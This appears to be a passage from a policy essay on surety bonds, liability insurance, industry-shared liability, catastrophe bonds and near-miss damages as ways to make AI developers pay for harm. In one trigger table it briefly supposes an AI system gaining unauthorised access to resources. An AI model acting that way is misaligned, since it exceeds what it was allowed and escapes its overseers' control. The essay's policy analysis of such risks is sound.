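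The bond is meant to move the burden of proof, and the cost of uncertainty, onto the company. Suppose a regulator sets the bond at its worst-case estimate of $50 million, and the company's research then shows that the worst case is no more than $20 million. The company gets $30 million back. If its capital costs 10% a year, that saves it $3 million annually, which might easily pay for the research. Costanza and Cornwell (1992) present the idea as a way to combine the principle that polluters should pay with the principle that society should take precautions before it has proof of harm.

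Kysar applied the proposal to nanotechnology, whose benefits and dangers were highly uncertain. In such cases, cost-benefit analysis tends to permit products that later prove harmful, while a strict precautionary rule blocks some that would have been harmless. A bond lets the company proceed if it accepts the financial risk. Kysar preferred surety bonds to cash deposits, partly because they usually cost companies less and partly because the surety would have its own reason to investigate the danger.

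A surety needs a rough estimate of the probability of a loss before it can set a premium. Perrings points out in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* that an activity with no precedent has no past outcomes on which to base that estimate. A surety asked to bond such an activity might demand collateral for the full amount, or refuse.

Kysar thinks a surety's refusal can be useful evidence that the potential harm is large compared with the benefit. But a surety may also refuse because it doesn't know how to assess the work, which probably explains the refusals over North Dakota's pension software.

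*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) identifies three other problems by comparing environmental bonds with bonds that employers might require from workers to discourage shirking. The first is moral hazard, because a company can hide careless behaviour and whoever holds the money may gain by declaring a breach. The second is that companies may lack the cash for a bond, and the third is that the law may restrict what a contract can make them forfeit. The paper's main example is farm pollution that reaches a river from many fields, where it is hard to prove which farm caused the damage.

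### How far these conditions hold for AI

Coal reclamation suits a bond because a regulator can estimate the cost, the mine eventually closes, and the damage is on land that a known company had permission to mine. A surety can also inspect the operator's finances and its record at other mines. Only some duties of AI developers and deployers meet these conditions.

AI bonding most closely resembles bonding in other industries when the duty falls due at the end of a service. A deployer could promise a hospital that, if the deployer closes, it will return the hospital's data and keep the system running for six months. The parties could estimate the cost, the obligation would have an end date, and nobody would have to prove that a model caused an injury. The surety would mainly need to judge the deployer's finances, as it does with a contractor.

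Harm to the public from a widely used model meets few of the conditions. It is difficult to prove which model was responsible, and there is no agreed worst-case cost or obvious date for the bond to end. Regulators can release a coal bond after the new vegetation has survived for five or ten years, depending on rainfall. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people can keep using them indefinitely. A bond for that model would have to last indefinitely too, or end on a date that had little to do with the risk.

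At first, a surety would probably know much more about an AI company's finances than about its safety work, so it might charge a careful developer as much as a careless one. In that case, the bond would do little to improve safety, even if it were large enough to compensate victims. The surety may get better at judging the risk with experience.

### Small companies

Any bond requirement will keep some companies out of the market. That is desirable if a company makes money only because other people bear its accident costs, and evidence from Texas suggests that bonding can remove some of these companies. But a bond requirement can also exclude companies that could have paid for their expected harm but have few assets, which is a loss.

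*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A rule that every owner must have $2 million would exclude people who could easily pay $100,000. Shavell warns that insurance requirements can shut out such owners too. A surety bond should be less restrictive than an asset test, because the company pays a premium and doesn't have to own the whole sum.

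This advantage disappears if the surety demands full collateral or refuses to issue the bond. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025), M&K Oil, a family company in Wyoming, tried several times to buy a surety bond but was refused and had to deposit the full amount in cash. Its chief executive did not know why. If a company's capital costs 10% a year, a $500,000 deposit costs it $50,000 a year, while a surety bond at a 2% premium would cost $10,000. Small AI companies could face the same difficulty, particularly while sureties have little experience with them.

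Basing the size of a bond on what a company's system could do would make more sense than exempting small companies. An exemption would be simple, but it would cover the companies least able to pay for harm. Utah now bases an operator's bond partly on the condition of its wells. If AI bonds were based on what a system could do, a three-person company that sells a tool for formatting slides would need little or no bond, while an equally small company that releases a model capable of serious harm would need a large one.

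Regulators should also be careful about expecting the same result in AI as in Texas. Production there moved to larger companies, which helped because they had better environmental records. There is no comparable evidence that large AI developers cause less harm than small ones, so a bond requirement that moved customers to the largest developers might not reduce harm.

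## Whether bonds or their alternatives could cover catastrophic AI harm

American sureties have enough capital to write a $1 billion bond for an AI developer, though they would probably want full collateral. A disaster on the scale of a pandemic would cost far more than sureties, insurers and investors could pay.

### How much sureties can write

The US Treasury lists the sureties that may write bonds for the federal government and sets a per-bond underwriting limit of 10% of each surety's own capital, a rule it traces back to 1906 (U.S. Treasury, 2022). According to the U.S. Treasury's *Department Circular 570* (2026), a surety can exceed the limit only by protecting the excess, for example with reinsurance (insurance that an insurer buys for itself) or by sharing the bond with other sureties.

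In the U.S. Treasury's *List of Certified Companies* (2024), these limits are $1.38 billion for Auto-Owners, $757 million for Berkley, $729 million for Cincinnati and $711 million for American Home Assurance. Together, those four could write a bond of almost $3.6 billion. Many other companies have limits below $20 million, and American Surety Company's is $753,000.

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, counts $1 billion of property damage as catastrophic. That is 200 times California's $5 million vehicle bond, and it is only the threshold at which the bill starts to apply. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that an AI-enabled catastrophe could cost as much or more. All American property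 and casualty insurers together had $1.2 trillion of capital in June 2025, according to *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2025), a report by the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. They also need that capital for claims on homes, cars and businesses.

Surety is a small part of the property and casualty insurance industry. Sureties made an underwriting profit of just over $2.35 billion in 2024, according to AM Best figures reported by Risk & Insurance. Since losses take 20% to 25% of premiums and expenses about half, that profit implies premiums of very roughly $8 billion to $9 billion. This is less than 1% of all property and casualty premiums in 2025, which the NAIC's *The 2025 Surplus Lines Industry* (2026) puts at $1.1 trillion. A single $1 billion loss would equal more than 40% of the sureties' 2024 underwriting profit.

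### Why a surety would want full collateral

Suppose a developer asks for a $1 billion bond, and the chance of a full payout is 2% a year. The surety's expected loss is $20 million a year, but a 1% premium, typical in construction, would bring in only $10 million. A construction surety can charge so little because it expects to recover most of what it pays from the contractor. An accident that used up a $1 billion bond might also bankrupt the developer, leaving nobody to reimburse the surety.

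The surety could charge more, but it has no claims history from which to estimate whether the probability is 2% or 5%. At 5%, its expected loss would be $50 million a year. Full collateral solves this problem for the surety, but the bond adds nothing to the money available, because the developer has supplied all of it. The collateral would also have to be cash or something similarly safe, because shares in the developer would lose their value in the same accident.

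Many bonds could also come due at once. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, point out that if only a few companies develop the most advanced models, one model's failure may affect many applications. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe the same problem in cyber insurance. Organisations in every industry rely on Windows or Amazon Web Services, so insurers can't spread the risk by covering different kinds of customers.

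A surety might bond 100 deployers for $10 million each, where each deployer has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the surety expects one a year, and the chance of five or more is only about 0.3%. If all the deployers use the same model and would fail together, the expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the surety has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion. The Treasury's limit wouldn't prevent this, because each bond is small. The surety would also have to seek repayment from 100 companies that had just suffered the same failure.

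### Strict liability without proof of payment

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The bill covers 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, property damage above $1 billion, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable, so if a small company fine-tunes a large company's model and the result causes a catastrophe, victims could collect all their damages from the large company. The bill exempts unaffiliated deployers.

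The bill also limits a developer's liability for a model whose weights it has published to reasonably foreseeable harm that occurs within five years of release. This would give a surety the end date that such models otherwise lack, although victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injury.

However, the bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance, post a bond or otherwise show that they can pay damages. Strict liability makes developers owe damages in more cases, but a developer whose assets are worth less than the damages can still lose only those assets.

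One clause might even worsen the shortage of money. It voids any contract that requires anyone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a developer for liability under the bill. The bill's findings suggest that the clause is aimed at contracts that pass liability on to customers. Read literally, though, it could also void liability insurance, since an insurer promises to indemnify the developer. A surety bond would probably remain valid, because the surety promises to pay the victims and the developer promises to indemnify the surety. A legislature that adopted the bill would do well to exempt insurers explicitly.

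### Compulsory insurance

Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, partly as an alternative to private auditing. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed private auditors. Weil objects that developers would choose lenient auditors, much as companies issuing securities shopped for lenient credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims.

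The insurer would base the premium on factors such as the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely the company deploys its models. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. A major training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would prompt a new assessment.

Weil limits the proposal to harms that private capital can pay for, and calls these the insurable layer. For larger harms, the insurer could not pay the full damages either, so it would have no more reason than a paid auditor to assess the risk correctly. Weil therefore wants insurers to disclose their assessments and be liable for false ones, and supports continued public oversight of the most extreme risks.

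Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI much safer, because insurers have had little success with cyber risk. Companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, so insurers lacked data, and they doubled or tripled many premiums after a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 that they did not expect. They also relied on questionnaires that missed important details of a customer's security, and set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers did not know which safeguards worked best, and their lawyers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong. Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer laws that make AI companies report incidents and safeguards.

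In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication. Insurers can also test AI systems by attacking them, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although the research predates that job and the company did not fund it.

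Trout also argues that crude pricing can still be useful. A premium based only on the scale of deployment makes a company pay more as it expands, even though it doesn't reward precautions. In the earlier example of a company with $100 million, a surety that couldn't observe precautions would charge $10 million, which is enough to stop a project that earns $8 million. Schwarcz and Wolff are therefore probably right that early premiums would do little to improve safety practices, but they could still discourage some dangerous projects.

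Trout's best evidence that insurers can price rare disasters comes from nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report estimated one in 20,000. For 100 reactors, that means one every four years versus one every 200. The insurers were roughly right. But a reactor's design may stay much the same for decades, while an AI developer can replace its model within months.

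Insurers would also have to be willing to sell the cover. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover, even for lawsuits far smaller than a catastrophe. Trout suggests that AI companies form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If they refuse, the government could make cover compulsory and require insurers to provide it through a joint company. American nuclear operators use both arrangements. A mutual could set common safety standards and monitor its members, but only a few large members, with similar risks, would share any loss.

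### Making the rest of the industry pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the harm, the others would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman bases the proposal on state insurance guaranty associations, which make insurers contribute when another insurer fails.

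Suppose a developer with $20 billion causes $100 billion of damage, and four other companies have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The four would owe $32 billion, $24 billion, $16 billion and $8 billion of the remaining $80 billion. Each would have a reason to watch its competitors and share safety tools with them, because a competitor's accident could cost it billions. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that companies can agree on safety practices.

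A developer might take more risks if its competitors will pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is to make competitors pay only after the responsible company has used up its own money, so that company has as much to lose as it does now. Friedman also considers making competitors pay earlier, in case the company's collapse would interrupt important safety work or let a less careful buyer acquire its technology. These earlier payments could be loans that the company has to repay.

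Weil compares the idea with the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability. The act can require a contribution for every licensed reactor in the country, but only after an accident at one of them. These contributions are called retrospective assessments.

The arrangement may be weaker in AI because it relies on the other companies still having money. An AI catastrophe could frighten investors away from the whole industry, just as falling demand weakened many coal companies at once. Surety bonds could help if each developer posted one guaranteeing its share of any assessment, up to a fixed amount. The surety would not have to predict how a model might cause harm or investigate who was to blame, because it would only be guaranteeing payment of a bill. It would still have to judge whether the developer could pay after an industry-wide shock, and might ask for collateral.

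### Government backstops

Governments can also share losses that private insurers will not bear alone. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused $32.5 billion of insured losses, insurers restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major construction projects stalled because banks required the cover before lending (Trout). Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act to keep terrorism insurance available and affordable, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026).

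The act makes the government share the cost of extreme losses, and it caps total payouts at $100 billion a year, about 0.6% of $16 trillion. Weil notes that Congress could choose a different cap for AI. But a promise of public money gives developers no reason to be careful unless the government charges them for it, and the government would find that price as hard to set as an insurer would. If a disaster harmed nearly everyone, the taxpayers funding the compensation would be among the victims.

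### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors before a disaster. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI. The developer sets up a separate company to hold the investors' money in safe assets, and pays the investors a yearly return called the coupon. If a defined disaster occurs, the company releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends, typically after three to five years.

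Unlike a surety, the investors have no right to recover their loss from the developer. They pay in advance, so victims don't depend on their ability to pay later. The terms would need to direct the money to victims, or a bankrupt developer's other creditors might try to claim it.

The proposal estimates the cost with a simple formula. It assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money each year and want an additional four to six times that amount for taking an uncertain risk:

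annual cost = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the money raised

If five leading developers each paid about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support between $350 million and $500 million of cover, at most half of the model bill's $1 billion threshold. At the same rates, $1 billion of cover would cost $100 million to $140 million a year, and $16 trillion would cost at least $1.6 trillion. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

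The result depends heavily on the 2% assumption, which is not based on any loss history. If investors expected to lose 5% instead, the same formula would give an annual cost of 25% to 35%, and $50 million would support no more than $200 million of coverage. Investors might also want a higher return because an AI disaster would probably lower the value of their AI shares, which hurricanes rarely do. Some funds could offset this risk by betting against technology stocks.

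A catastrophe bond could make a developer less careful, because investors would pay for damage that the developer might otherwise have to cover. AI Frontiers therefore proposes adding a surcharge to the coupon, based on an independent index of each developer's safety practices. The surcharge could only be as reliable as this index, which does not exist yet, though organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already test models for dangerous capabilities.

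The bond also needs a trigger that investors and developers can agree on in advance:

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | The payment follows a finding of responsibility | Victims may wait years |
| A measured event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of resources | Payment can be quick | The event may occur without much harm, or serious harm may occur without the event |
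| AI-related losses across the industry pass a set total | Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible | A careful developer's bond may pay for a careless competitor |

The industry-loss trigger still requires someone to decide which losses AI caused. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of malware that an attacker writes with an AI tool. The victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

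AI Frontiers suggests combining two triggers. The money would move into escrow when a measured event occurred, and a court would decide later whether to release it. This would protect the money while the case continued, but victims would wait as long as they would with a judgment bond. Releasing part of the money immediately for emergency costs would be a sensible compromise.

### Whether investors can price the unforeseeable

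A related proposal, the AI risk bond, would let each developer define its own trigger. Its supporters argue that nobody can list every way an AI system might misbehave, so a regulator's list would soon be out of date. Accredited auditors would review the trigger and the developer's risk management, and investors would decide what return they wanted.

The theory behind it treats the effect of an AI system as a random number Z, where negative values are harmful. Investors lose everything if Z falls to a threshold τ or below. If they believe that Z follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean μ and spread s, the probability of a payout is:

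p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

Investors can instead put their money in a safe asset that returns r for each dollar. In a competitive market, the bond's return R, which they receive only if there is no payout, must make them equally satisfied with either choice. With a standard formula for risk aversion, where a higher a means more dislike of risk, this gives:

1 − e^(−aR) = (1 − e^(−ar)) / (1 − p)

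For example, suppose a is 1 and the safe asset returns $1.04 per dollar. If investors believe p is 2%, the AI bond must return about $1.08 per dollar to attract them. At 4% it must return $1.12, and at 10% about $1.27. Above roughly 35%, no return is high enough. A developer can therefore lower its costs by convincing investors that its system is less likely to cause serious harm.

The weakness is that p is investors' estimate, which may be far from the true probability. If the true probability is 10% and investors believe it is 2%, the developer pays much too little. The auditors can't reliably correct this error, because they would certify that the developer manages risk well without predicting what its system will do. In the usual case, where the expected effect is better than the threshold, greater confidence also reduces the return that investors want, so a developer could benefit from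 a reassuring report even if its system was no safer.

Letting developers write the trigger would also give them a reason to make it too narrow. The formula implies that investors would accept a lower return on a bond that almost never pays out, because they would be more likely to keep their money. The developer would save money too, and only victims would lose. Supporters instead expect investors to penalize a narrow trigger by demanding a higher return. If the formula is right, a regulator would have to set at least a minimum trigger on victims' behalf.

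Bond prices could still usefully summarize what informed people believe, particularly about harms that auditors can test for, but they can't supply information that the developer, auditors and investors all lack.

### Damages for near misses

Another option is to punish a developer before a catastrophe happens, while the developer is still in business and can pay. Weil proposes that when a developer's conduct causes a smaller harm and nearly causes a catastrophe, a court should award punitive damages that reflect the danger.

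Suppose a practice has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm that no court could ever collect, and a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss that leads to a lawsuit. The expected uncollectable harm is $1 billion a year. To make the developer face that cost, the court would have to award $10 billion after a near miss:

damages = probability of catastrophe × uncollectable harm / probability of a near miss

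The developer could then save $1 billion a year in expected damages by abandoning the practice. But the court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If it thought the chance was 1 in 100,000, the award would fall to $100 million. The developer would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the method needs compulsory reporting and protection for whistleblowers. And if the correct award is larger than the developer's assets, the developer is again judgment-proof.

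These damages don't create a fund for the victims of a later catastrophe, but they could influence a developer's decisions about harms too large for any fund to cover. Weil includes catastrophes that would leave the legal system unable to function. Nobody could then bring a claim, and a surety or insurer might no longer exist to pay it. A catastrophe bond would also fail to pay out if the banks and markets that held its money had collapsed.

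Only measures that take effect before such harms occur can help with them. These include damages for near misses, direct regulation, and bonds that pay out when a developer breaks a safety rule, even if nobody has been hurt. Weil adds that precautions against insurable losses, such as protecting models from theft and monitoring what AI agents do, would also reduce the most extreme risks. That seems right when insurable and extreme failures begin the same way and differ mainly in scale. It is less convincing when the only effective precaution is not to build or release a model, because a developer insured only against smaller losses would have little financial reason to give up the model's profits.
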